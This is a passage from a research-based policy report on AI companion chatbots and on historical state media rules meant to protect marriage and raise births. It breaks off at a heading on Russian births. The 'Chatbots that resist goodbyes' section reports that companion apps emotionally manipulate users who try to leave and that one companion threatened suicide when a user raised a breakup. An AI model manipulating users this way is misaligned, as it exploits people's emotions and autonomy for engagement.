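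The same team surveyed Character.AI users again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). The first survey had 1,182 responses and the second had 439. With initial well-being taken into account, how much people engaged with chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. But people who were still heavily engaged at the second survey reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, and this accounted for most of the link.

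That fits the fear that chatbots crowd out human company. However, the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have turned to a chatbot as a result. The link was also weak, since users whose engagement was one standard deviation above average spent only about 0.15 standard deviations less time with people. And 63% of the original participants dropped out, which a statistical correction can only partly make up for.

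Only 3.6% of those who were still using chatbots at the second survey described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner, so the results provide little evidence about people in love with a chatbot.

### What the trials found

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when lonely people choose to use chatbots, because chance decides who uses one. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 people and told half to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and the others to play word games for the same time. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (which includes a sense of belonging) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group after one week and after two,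 but the difference had disappeared by the end.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, and mostly thought the effects were good. Replika also wasn't unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games had been more habit-forming when the researchers checked four weeks later.

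This is reassuring about light use. But only 78 people completed the Replika task, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect, or a serious one that affected one user in a hundred. Participants were also paid to chat for three weeks, which is very different from choosing a chatbot partner and staying with it for two years.

The largest trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of using a chatbot. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

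On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. The differences between the groups were small and do not all point the same way:

- People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also less dependent on the chatbot.
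- People who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but these advantages faded among heavy users.

In the most worrying result, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the trial, like a survey, can't show that the extra time caused these differences. Someone having a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more and also ended up lonelier.

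Participants in the trial averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. About 72% had never used a companion chatbot. So we can't learn much from the trial about someone who spends every evening with a virtual boyfriend.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same trial. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had talked to ChatGPT about personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while preferences hardly changed among those who had discussed impersonal topics. Because the researchers had assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift.

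Shi and her co-authors take this as a warning about human relationships, but participants only stated a preference. Nobody checked whether they called their friends less. Some may have found that ChatGPT was better at this than they had thought.

Researchers can assign people to use a chatbot but not to fall in love with one. A more useful trial would recruit people who already have an AI partner and pay a random half of them to stop talking to it for a month. If their sleep, friendships and mood improved compared with the others', that would be much better evidence of harm than anything available now.

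### Is romance the problem?

Romantic chatbots may disrupt people's lives less than some other kinds of companion do, which would count against the idea that romance is especially harmful. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, found 8,207 interactions in which chatbots played ten different roles, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction. With romantic partners, the signs were often that people used the chatbot to manage their mood (38%) or had become strongly attached to it (15%). Disruption to daily life, including damage to offline relationships, came up more often with chatbots that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with romantic partners.

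These figures don't prove that a chatbot coach is more dangerous than a chatbot lover, because the researchers inferred signs of addiction from what people chose to post. In the Character.AI community, they also used only popular posts, which may be more dramatic than most. But the results are a reason to doubt that a rule against romance would cover most of the harm.

Dependence on a chatbot is also different from harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chats that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, excluding role play. They found at least one sign of overreliance, such as finding it hard to stop or leaving important judgments to the chatbot, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. The true rate of harm may be higher, since a lost friendship appears in a transcript only if the user mentions it. Still, a provider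 that treated every sign of dependence as harm would interrupt many people who were not being harmed.

The evidence on teenagers comes mainly from their own accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used a language model to search 895,600 Reddit posts for those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Users described companions as a source of comfort and a way to explore their identity or rehearse relationships, but also described dependence, trouble at school, withdrawal from people and characters that drifted into unwanted romance or sex.

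The researchers searched for posts about topics such as attachment and distress, so they cannot say how common these problems are. But they found that users who knew a companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. If the law requires a notice that says "this is an AI", it may prevent deception, but it probably won't stop users from becoming attached.

The case for protecting minors therefore rests on caution more than on measured harm. The American deaths are a good reason for caution.

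### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Manipulation is easier to study than loneliness, because researchers can read the chatbot's replies. In a 2025 paper, De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with a character and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each app, and two people judged whether the replies were emotionally manipulative.

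On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to consider more than profit, and it shows that a companion can be warm without manipulating people.

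The other companies may not have planned these replies. A language model trained on melodramatic fiction may write like a clingy lover without being instructed to, and users write many of the characters on Character.AI. But the companies could filter such replies out, and they gain if users stay.

To test whether the replies work, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random.

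| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm, as role play | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

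All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the plain goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, as they would be with a person.

A minute and a half does little harm, and these people had only just met Jessie. The experiment could not measure how such replies affect someone in love, who may say goodbye to the same character every night for years. The tactics are also risky for companies, because they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to complain about it to others.

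Real romances provide worse examples. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who were or had been in AI relationships, probably the same people as in Chen's other paper. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care, begged for their love and started unwanted sexual conversations. One companion threatened suicide when a user suggested breaking up.

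This is the best evidence for regulating companion chatbots for adults, particularly through consumer protection. A government could ban such conduct without deciding whether people should love a chatbot. China already does part of this by requiring providers to let users leave.

### Do AI partners replace dating, marriage or births?

There is no direct evidence that having an AI partner affects whether people date, marry or have children. No published study appears to have followed people with AI partners and measured these outcomes. Even a good study would need several years, because today's companions are new and people usually take a long time to marry and have children.

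The indirect evidence is mixed. Chen's participants said they had become less interested in human romance, and heavy users in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up spent less time with other people. Both findings are consistent with chatbots replacing human partners. But 59% of participants in that study's first wave were in a romantic relationship. In the team's 2025 survey, single people were slightly less likely than others to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. We would expect the opposite if chatbots mostly stood in for a missing partner.

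An AI romance can fit into people's lives in very different ways. Five of the people interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) also had a human partner. One woman first asked a chatbot for workout advice, then began to talk about her unhappy marriage, and eventually held a wedding with it. She avoids wearing the ring when her husband is at home. The chatbot may be a threat to her marriage or a way of enduring it. Another participant's AI relationship did not prevent them from starting one with a person, and they then ended the AI relationship.

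Chatbots might also reduce marriage by raising their users' standards. Suppose a woman's AI relationship convinces her that she deserves better, and she decides not to marry a man who treats her badly. There would be one fewer marriage, though she is better off. Evidence that chatbots reduce marriage would therefore matter a great deal to a pronatalist, but it wouldn't show that the chatbots harm their users.

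### When a companion disappears

The harm of losing a companion chatbot is easier to study than the harm of having one, because the company decides when the loss happens. Lonely people may seek out Replika, but they did not choose the change the company made in February 2023. If their distress jumped that week, their earlier loneliness cannot explain the jump.

After the Italian order, Replika removed erotic role play for users worldwide. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Some wrote about their heartbreak on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

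De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February of that year. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and their share stayed unusually high for most of the month. The researchers found no comparable shift at the same time in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

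Sixty-three posts is a small number, and keyword searches pick up irrelevant posts. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly described such struggles, and 32 linked them to changes in Replika. People who didn't mind the update also had little reason to post. The study is good evidence that the change hurt some users, but it doesn't show what proportion.

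The distress was about more than sex. In a later experiment, the same team asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update that made their companion cold and uninterested in them. On a 100-point scale of mourning, they averaged 51, compared with 8 for users who imagined an update that changed nothing. Users who imagined a more capable companion that was also in love with 600 others averaged 40.

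Some users also grieve when a general-purpose assistant changes. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) quotes one person from a Reddit community for people with AI partners: "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5." According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then announced its retirement in early 2026.

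The complete shutdown of a companion app can feel like a death. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes how, when the app Soulmate closed, some users grieved for a partner they thought was gone for good, while others tried to "reincarnate" theirs on another service. Nguyen and colleagues add that some Soulmate users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

The Chinese shutdowns of July 2026 probably affected many more people, but nobody appears to have measured the results, so the evidence is anecdotal. Li Linlin, who is 24, told Fortune that she cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. She never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. She also said that ByteDance's replacement app wasn't the same. Other users deleted the apps in protest,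 or uploaded their chat histories elsewhere in the hope of reviving their partners. Some urged each other to phone the authorities and the companies.

The shutdown harmed Li by causing her grief, whether or not the relationship was good for her. People also suffer when they give up cigarettes, but they are usually glad later. Some of those who lost a companion in July may now be seeing more of their friends, and others may be lonelier, but no study has followed them for long enough to find out.

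### How to phase in a rule

Even a government that is sure companions are harmful should consider the harm of ending them. The simplest way to reduce that harm is to apply a new rule to new relationships first. Replika eventually did something similar in March 2023, when it let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version of their companion. In the experiment with the cold companion, the option to go back reduced the mourning score from 51 to 39, still far above the score when nothing changed.

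Some relationships will have to end, for instance because the law bars minors from having AI partners, but the user should have some control over how. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for companion users, found that people who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. No platform had designed a way for these relationships to end. A rule could require platforms to give users several weeks' notice, a copy of their chat history and a choice of the last day within that period. Doubao's users at least had time to save their conversations, unlike Qianwen's.

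Companies should also say plainly whether the change is permanent. People who believed they could still get their companion back got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. This is consistent with the finding that an option to go back helps, because Replika's users could restore their companions, while someone who keeps rewriting prompts to revive a deleted boyfriend may never succeed.

The worst approach may be to keep the companion but stop it from being affectionate. New York risks doing this when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A fifteen-year-old may open an app that day and find that her chatbot boyfriend denies they have a relationship and cannot mention anything she told him before. She would feel much as Replika users did after its update. The law takes effect only about nine weeks after the governor signed it, but companies can still warn teenagers in advance, explain that the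 law has changed and tell them where to find help.

Some rules don't need to be phased in. A ban on chatbots manipulating users who try to say goodbye can apply immediately because it doesn't take away anyone's partner. A ban on encouraging self-harm can also apply immediately, and delaying it could lead to deaths.

Companies should also have to give notice of closures that no government ordered. Character.AI's users, for example, will lose their characters if the bankrupt company finds no buyer.

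If a government requires companies to shut down companion chatbots, it could have the companies remove users' access in stages, in random order. Researchers could then compare people who had lost their companions with people who still had them to find out whether ending these relationships helps users.

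## How have states regulated media to protect marriage and raise births?

Governments have tried to protect marriage and raise births by stopping people from publishing contraceptive advice, praising childlessness or making adultery look attractive on screen. France in 1920 and Russia in 2024 openly wanted more births. The American Comstock Act and Hollywood's Production Code were meant to protect public morals, the standards of decency that a society wants to keep even when breaking them harms nobody.

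Protecting public morals is a separate reason for regulation from protecting children or raising births. Morals rules restrict adults as well as children, and they aren't meant to change the number of births. A government that only wants more births has no reason to object to indecency itself. China's ban on sexually explicit companion chatbots for adults is mainly a morals rule.

| Rule | Main declared ground | In force |
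|---|---|---|
| Comstock Act, United States | Public morals | 1873 to 1971 for contraception; the rest is still law |
| Law of 31 July 1920, France | More births | Until 1967 for contraceptive advice; longer for "antinatalist" propaganda |
| Production Code, Hollywood | Public morals | 1930 to the late 1960s |
| "Childfree" propaganda law, Russia | More births and traditional values | Since November 2024 |
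| Notice on television performers, China | Public taste and morals | Since September 2021 |

### The Comstock Act

The Comstock Act banned contraceptives, and information about them, from the American mail. Congress passed it in March 1873 after little debate, according to Rierson's *Comstock Act (1873)*. The text in U.S. Congress' *Comstock Act (1873)* lists obscene publications, then "any article or thing designed or intended for the prevention of conception", along with any book, advertisement or notice explaining where or how to get one. The law applied the same ban to pornography and to a doctor's leaflet advising a married woman on spacing her children.

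An early draft of the Comstock Act had an exception for physicians, according to an article on the history site Bunk. The final Act covered even physicians' writings on birth control and did not define obscenity, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

The Comstock Act's official title names its target as "obscene Literature and Articles of immoral Use", and its text sets no population goal. Anthony Comstock, the campaigner behind the law, was a devout Protestant appalled by the sexual permissiveness he saw in New York.

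Comstock helped enforce the Act himself as a Post Office agent. Postal inspectors read private letters to catch people discussing birth control or abortion, and offenders risked prison, large fines or hard labour. Many states had their own laws, the oldest dating from the 1840s. Connecticut's law of 1879 went further than the federal Act by making it a crime to use contraceptives, even within marriage. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1965.

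The federal ban on contraceptives weakened gradually. In 1936 an appeals court allowed doctors to import them, and in 1971 Congress removed contraception from the Comstock Act. The rest of the Act is still law, and some opponents of abortion now want officials to enforce it as an absolute ban. The legal scholars Siegel and Ziegler, writing in the Yale Law Journal, call this a misreading of an obscenity law and argue that Americans have never enacted such a ban.

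### The French law of 1920

France banned much of the same information, but its aim was to raise births after losing 1,325,000 young men in the First World War. On 23 July 1920, deputies began debating the bill at three in the afternoon and by six had passed it by 521 votes to 55. The deputy Lucien Neuwirth recalled this in the 1967 debates reprinted in the Assemblée nationale's *La pilule devient légale*.

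A Belgian parliamentary report from 1921 reproduces the French law in full (Brifaut, in *Proposition de loi sur la répression des outrages publics aux bonnes mœurs*). Under Article 3, anyone who described ways to prevent pregnancy in order to promote contraception faced one to six months in prison and a fine. The same penalties applied to propaganda "contre la natalité" (against the birth rate), so a speaker who urged workers to have fewer children could go to prison without mentioning any method. Encouraging abortion carried up to three years in prison, even if no abortion followed.

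Supporters of the bill were open about its purpose. The member who presented it to the French Senate said it would end "a real national danger". Paul Morucci, a socialist doctor who opposed it, told deputies that the state should prepare the cradle before demanding the child. He said most women who had abortions were trying to escape poverty or scandal, and that the law would not deter them.

The police and courts enforced the law unevenly. According to *Jeanne Humbert*, an illustrated biography by MLT and OLT, a court sentenced the birth-control campaigner and her husband to two years in prison in November 1921. The maximum sentence for contraceptive propaganda was six months, so the court presumably also convicted them of encouraging abortion. But between the wars French courts convicted hardly more than a hundred people a year for abortion itself, according to N-IUSSP's *Eradicating induced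 abortion?*. Enforcement became much harsher under the wartime Vichy regime and the governments that followed it. Courts tried 26,000 abortion cases between 1940 and 1949.

The French family planning movement began campaigning for repeal in 1956. In the debate that followed, both sides kept returning to the birth rate. De Luca Barrusse's *Le complexe de la dénatalité* identifies it as apparently the most persistent argument. Neuwirth, a Gaullist, made a partly pronatalist case for legal contraception. He argued that it delays births more than it prevents them, and that women who avoided abortions would also avoid the sterility abortions often caused.

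Parliament accepted his bill in December 1967. The final text, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à la régulation des naissances* (1967), repealed the old articles on contraception, so women in France could now get the pill from a pharmacy. It also introduced a ban on campaigning for smaller families, which an earlier Sénat version words as "Toute propagande antinataliste est interdite" ("All antinatalist propaganda is forbidden").

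*The Right to Know?* (Pavard, 2019) shows that that ban remained in force well after France legalised abortion in 1975. The ban also made the government cautious about its own messages, and France did not launch a national information campaign on contraception until 1981.

### Hollywood's Production Code

American film companies wrote the Production Code themselves, largely to keep governments from censoring them. In 1922 alone, 22 state legislatures considered censorship bills, according to Digital History's *Film Censorship*. The threat was serious because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that film companies could not rely on guarantees of free speech. Also in 1922, the companies set up a trade association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general, who offered self-regulation as an alternative to censorship.

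*The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, from the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, states, "The sanctity of the institution of marriage and the home shall be upheld." Film-makers could use adultery in a plot, but could not justify it or make it attractive. They also had to handle love triangles carefully, so that audiences would not turn against marriage as an institution. A film about a happy affair would have broken these rules even if it showed only a kiss.

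The Hays Code's declared purpose was to keep films from lowering viewers' moral standards. It wasn't meant to raise births, and it even banned scenes of childbirth, including in silhouette. It also forbade films to show sexual relationships between black and white people, so its protection of marriage didn't extend to marriages between them.

At first nobody enforced the Code, and it had almost no effect on films, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Early Hollywood Censorship Code Adopted*. In 1934, when Catholic groups were organising boycotts, the industry set up the Production Code Administration to approve scripts and finished films. The big studios agreed not to release anything without its approval. They also owned many of the best cinemas, so an independent producer who ignored the Code had trouble finding an audience.

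The industry heavily revised the Code in 1966 and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. Film-makers could then portray adultery as they liked, and cinemas could keep children out of films rated for adults.

### Russia's ban on "childfree" propaganda

In November 2024, Russia made it illegal to promote a decision not to have children. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma bans ‘childfree propaganda’* (2024) explains that the ban changed six federal laws. Officials can now block websites that carry such material, and films containing it cannot get a distribution licence. The ban also covers advertising and the media.

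Russia's ban on childlessness propaganda defines propaganda broadly. In the translation given in Memorial Centre's *The State Duma passed a law banning childlessness propaganda* (2024), the definition includes "creating the attractiveness of refusing to have children", presenting parenthood and childlessness as socially equal, and arousing interest in childlessness. An essay arguing that a childless teacher contributes as much to society as a mother of three could fall under this definition. According to The Moscow Times (2024), legal experts warned that the law might also restrict teaching teenagers about contraception.

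Human Rights Watch's *New Chapter in Kremlin's Harmful 'Traditional Values' Crusade* (2024) reports that the ruling party, United Russia, said the bill would protect "family values" and counter "depopulation". At the request of the Russian Orthodox Church, parliament made one exception, which allowed people to promote monastic life and vows of celibacy. This suggests that protecting family values mattered as well as raising births, because monks don't have children either, and a law meant only to raise births would have no reason to exempt the promotion of monastic life. Parliament did not adopt other proposed exceptions for people who cited their health or lack of money.

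Fines can reach 400,000 roubles (about $3,800) for an individual and 5 million roubles (about $48,300) for an organisation, according to Meduza's *Putin bans ‘childfree propaganda’ and adoption of Russian children* (2024). Courts can also suspend an organisation's activities for up to 90 days, and foreigners can face expulsion.

The first recorded fine was given to a woman in Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The Kyiv Independent's *Woman in Russian-occupied Crimea fined for promoting child-free lifestyle online* describes the posts that the occupation authorities published as evidence, including a meme of the director Quentin Tarantino with the words "Making movies, not babies". She allegedly left the posts on her page after the law took effect, and the case showed that an old joke could be an offence. Kyiv Post gives the fine as 50,000 roubles (about $500), far below the maximum.

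According to the Memorial Centre's lawyer, numerous online communities that discussed the difficulties of motherhood closed before parliament had finished voting. They over-complied, since complaining about sleepless nights is not the same as telling people to stay childless. But the definition was so vague that administrators could not be sure the law distinguished between the two.

The law remains in force, and the Russian state has begun to prescribe content as well as forbid it. In August 2026 the largest film studios received draft guidelines for strengthening the family "as a traditional Russian spiritual and moral value", according to Argumenty Nedeli's *Family Cinema in Russia* (2026). The guidelines are officially voluntary, but film critics cited in BFM.ru's *Recommendations on the Family for Russian Film-makers* (2026) say that earlier recommendations became compulsory in practice.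 Public-service advertising will also have to show prosperous families with many children, partly to raise the birth rate, according to Salenkov (2026) in Euronews' *"Traditional Values"*.

A further bill would punish material that "discredits" traditional values in general. A parliamentary committee recommended it for a first reading in November 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian lawmakers move to start fining ordinary citizens for ‘discrediting traditional values’* (2026). The internet regulator Roskomnadzor and the culture ministry would decide what counts, using a presidential decree that lists "a strong family" among the values. Services that removed the material within 24 hours would escape liability, so they would have good reason to delete material before considering whether it broke the law.

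It is unclear who would be liable under the bill. Novaya Gazeta Europe says owners of social media accounts could be fined, but lawyers cited in Regions.ru's *Can You Be Fined for a Post About Being Childfree?* (2026) say only owners and administrators of social networks and video services would be liable.

### China's turn from fewer births to more

China spent decades telling people to have fewer children before it began encouraging them to have more. A slogan from the mid-1970s, in Thornton's translation, was "one is not too few, two is enough, three is too many". In 1980 the Communist Party announced the one-child policy in an open letter to its members. The declared aim was economic. Deng Xiaoping wanted average output per person to reach $1,000 by 2000, and government scientists calculated that this required limiting the population.

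The state built an organisation to spread and enforce the message. By 2005 it had more than half a million administrative and professional staff, helped by 1.2 million officials in villages and neighbourhoods. From 1991, an official who missed the local birth target could fail an evaluation regardless of other achievements. Propaganda was one part of a system that also relied on permits, surveillance and penalties.

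After ending the one-child policy in 2016, Chinese officials used some of the same methods to encourage births that they had used to limit them. That September, the birth-planning department in the city of Yichang published an open letter urging members of the Communist Party and its youth league to lead the way in having a second child. In October 2024, the National Health Commission posted an article called "Four Major Benefits of Childbirth for Women", which said that pregnancy made women smarter. Readers mocked it, and the article soon disappeared.

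Outside government, Liang Jianzhang, founder of the travel company Ctrip, and his co-author Huang Wenzheng wanted officials to go further. They complained that comments against having children outnumbered those in favour by ten to one on major platforms, and called on the government to work with platforms and the media to "cultivate positive views on marriage and childbearing". The 2026 Spring Festival campaign against posts that exaggerated the "fear of marriage" was close to what they wanted.

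Television rules are less obviously connected with births. On 2 September 2021 China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, told broadcasters to "resolutely put an end to sissy men and other abnormal aesthetics". The notice covered performers' style, clothes and make-up. It also banned reality shows starring celebrities' children and talent shows that train pop idols.

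The regulator said it wanted programmes to have a correct political direction and healthy taste. Its notice does not define when a male singer looks too feminine, but the regulator can hold broadcasters responsible for what they show, so they have to judge for themselves. The regulator has not publicly withdrawn the notice.

The notice does not mention marriage or births, so its text supports only the explanation based on taste and morals. Some observers have linked it to the falling birth rate, on the theory that officials wanted young men to look more like future husbands and fathers. Officials may have had both motives, but the timing of the notice is not enough to show that it was a population measure.

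### How one justification carries another

A government may use a respectable or familiar justification to pass a rule it wants for another reason. The clearest example is Belgium, where legislators cited the birth rate to argue for a morals law.

The Belgian bill added contraceptive advertising to the penal code's section on offences against decency, in a list that began with indecent songs, pamphlets and pictures. But when the deputy Brifaut recommended it in 1921, he talked mainly about depopulation. He said a nation was only as strong as its "human capital", and that, compared with Germany, countries with few births were losing the equivalent of a great battle every day. He blamed the decline above all on publicity for contraception and abortion, and praised the French law as even stricter.

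Belgium banned contraceptive advertising in 1923, and the ban lasted until the 1970s. About a century after the law passed, a scholar was still asking, in the title of the article *Utilité publique ou moralité publique*, whether it had served public utility or public morality. The ban's placement in the penal code suggests a moral aim, as the Chambre des Représentants' *Proposition de loi abrogeant les alinéas 7, 8 et 9* (1968) shows, but Brifaut's speech suggests that the aim was to raise births. That demographic motive is not apparent from the statute alone.

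The Belgian case is a reason to take the suspicions about China's companion rules seriously, but nothing like Brifaut's report has appeared in China.

Hollywood justified limits on films for all viewers partly as a way to protect children. The Production Code accepted that "maturer minds" could watch some subjects without harm. However, it argued that a film reached every class of viewer at once, and that admitting only adults to a cinema was "only partially effective". Adults therefore got films that were supposed to be safe for the young. The Code suggested special theatres for adults as a solution. The case for limiting what adults could watch depended on the difficulty of keeping children out, so it became much weaker once the industry thought cinemas could check ages reliably enough.

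The French law of 1967 better separated protecting young people from population policy. The Senate's version required people under 21 to have a prescription recording a parent's written consent to buy certain contraceptives. A separate article banned antinatalist propaganda, which made it clear that the ban served population policy.

Russian legislators first sought to restrict information for children, then openly sought to do the same for adults. In 2022, members of parliament and the regional assembly of Bashkortostan proposed to classify information about voluntary childlessness as harmful to children's health and development. The government did not support the bill, objecting that it failed to define its main terms and that Russian law already kept children from information "denying family values".

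That reply should have ended the matter if protecting children had been the only aim. But legislators returned in September 2024 with a ban that covered the whole population. They put the penalties in the same article as those for "propaganda" about gay relationships. That article had applied only to material for minors until parliament extended it to adults in 2022.

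## Did those media rules work, and does the comparison hold for chatbots?

Some of the old rules did raise births, but they did so by restricting access to contraceptives or abortion. Nobody has shown that censoring what people read or watch about family life makes them have more children. The comparison helps predict how chatbot users will get around a rule, but it is a poor guide to whether the rule would lead to more marriages or births.

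### The Comstock laws and the pill

The best evidence comes from American state laws modelled on the federal Comstock Act. Bailey (2009), in *Momma's Got the Pill*, used differences in the wording of these laws. Twenty-four states banned the sale of contraceptives, some with an exception for doctors, while others banned only advertising and information.

The wording mattered little until the pill came on the market in 1957. Before then, couples relied on condoms and diaphragms, which they could buy by post. Only doctors and pharmacists could supply the pill, and they risked their licences in a state with a sales ban. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's law, and other states began to repeal theirs. If the sales bans raised births, the effect should have appeared after 1957 and faded after 1965.

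By 1965, married women in states that banned contraceptive sales were 25 to 30% less likely to have ever used the pill than women elsewhere in the same region. The gap in birth rates between the two groups of states had also grown by then, by about 8 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, and at least half of that increase had disappeared by 1970. Bailey estimates that the bans led to about 124,600 extra births in 1965.

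The gap also appeared when Bailey compared states that banned sales with states that banned only advertising and information. So births were higher because people lacked the pill, not because they didn't know about it. Information bans were easy to get around. The pill's maker, G.D. Searle, encouraged magazines such as Time and Reader's Digest to report on its trials, and sent doctors mass mailings "warning" them that the drug had contraceptive side effects.

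The main weakness is that the laws weren't randomly assigned, so something else might have kept births high in the states with sales bans. That other cause would have had to begin around 1957, fade after 1965 and leave the use of other contraceptives unchanged. The surveys of pill use also covered only married white women, and some of the samples were small.

Censorship can backfire. In 1877 Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant stood trial in London over a book on family planning. Beach and Hanlon write in *Censorship family planning and historical fertility transition* that the pair had sought the trial to challenge the censorship laws. Births in Britain began to fall sharply that year. In *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, Beach and Hanlon found that births also fell among culturally British households in Canada, the United States and South Africa, relative to their neighbours.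 The two economists call the trial a "plausible catalyst", and the timing doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Romania's abortion ban

People who think a state can force births up often cite Romania. In October 1966, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government issued Decree 770, which banned abortion for most women under 45 with fewer than four children. Births nearly doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and the fertility rate rose from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7.

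The rise did not last. Women got illegal abortions or found other ways to avoid having children, and by 1983 the rate was back to about two. Thousands of women died from unsafe abortions before a new government lifted the ban in December 1989.

Media control cannot explain the jump in births, because the Communist state had controlled newspapers and broadcasting since the late 1940s and births had fallen anyway. But in 1966, women who were already pregnant, or soon became pregnant, suddenly lost legal access to abortion, which had been the country's main method of birth control.

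### Television and family size

Television can probably change how many children people want. In Brazil it seems to have lowered births, although the government had no such aim. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied the spread of Globo, the network that made nearly all of the country's soap operas. Its signal reached different areas in different years, so they could compare areas that had it with areas that did not yet.

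Families in the soap operas were much smaller than real Brazilian families. In 115 of the soap operas, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Brazilian women had nearly six children on average in 1970. In a 2008 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that Globo's signal cut a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average. Two extra years of schooling had about the same effect. The drop was largest among women aged 35 to 44 and was not significant among those under 25.

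The programmes' content seems to have mattered, not just access to television. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births, and parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their children after soap opera characters. The programmes may have affected marriages too. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown impact social behaviors* reports that the share of women who were divorced or separated was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher in areas with Globo.

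The researchers knew which areas received the signal but not who watched. Politicians also gave broadcasting licences to their allies, so the areas that received Globo were not chosen at random, though births there had not begun to fall before it arrived. Even if the estimate is right, Globo accounts for only a small part of the fall in Brazil's fertility rate, which halved between 1970 and 1991, so censors could have prevented little of it by requiring heroines to have larger families.

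The American evidence is weaker. *16 and Pregnant* was an MTV reality show about teenage mothers. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, found that it reduced teenage births by 4.3%, which they estimated was 24% of the fall in American teenage births over the period they studied. They compared places where many people watched the show with places where few did. Because local teenage pregnancy might affect interest in the show, they predicted each place's audience from how popular MTV had been there before the show began.

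This method works only if teenage births in the two kinds of place would have followed the same path without the show. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner argue in *A cautionary tale of evaluating identifying assumptions* that they would not have. The effect vanished when they allowed for different trends in places with different ethnic make-up or unemployment, and a similar effect appeared in years before the show existed. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, they challenged the evidence from Google searches and tweets that the show had made teenagers more interested in contraception. Kearney and Levine stood by their approach in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), replying that the critics had reproduced their original estimates. But reproducing an estimate does not prove that the show caused the fall, and the 4.3% is too doubtful to base a policy on.

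### Russian births since the 2024 law

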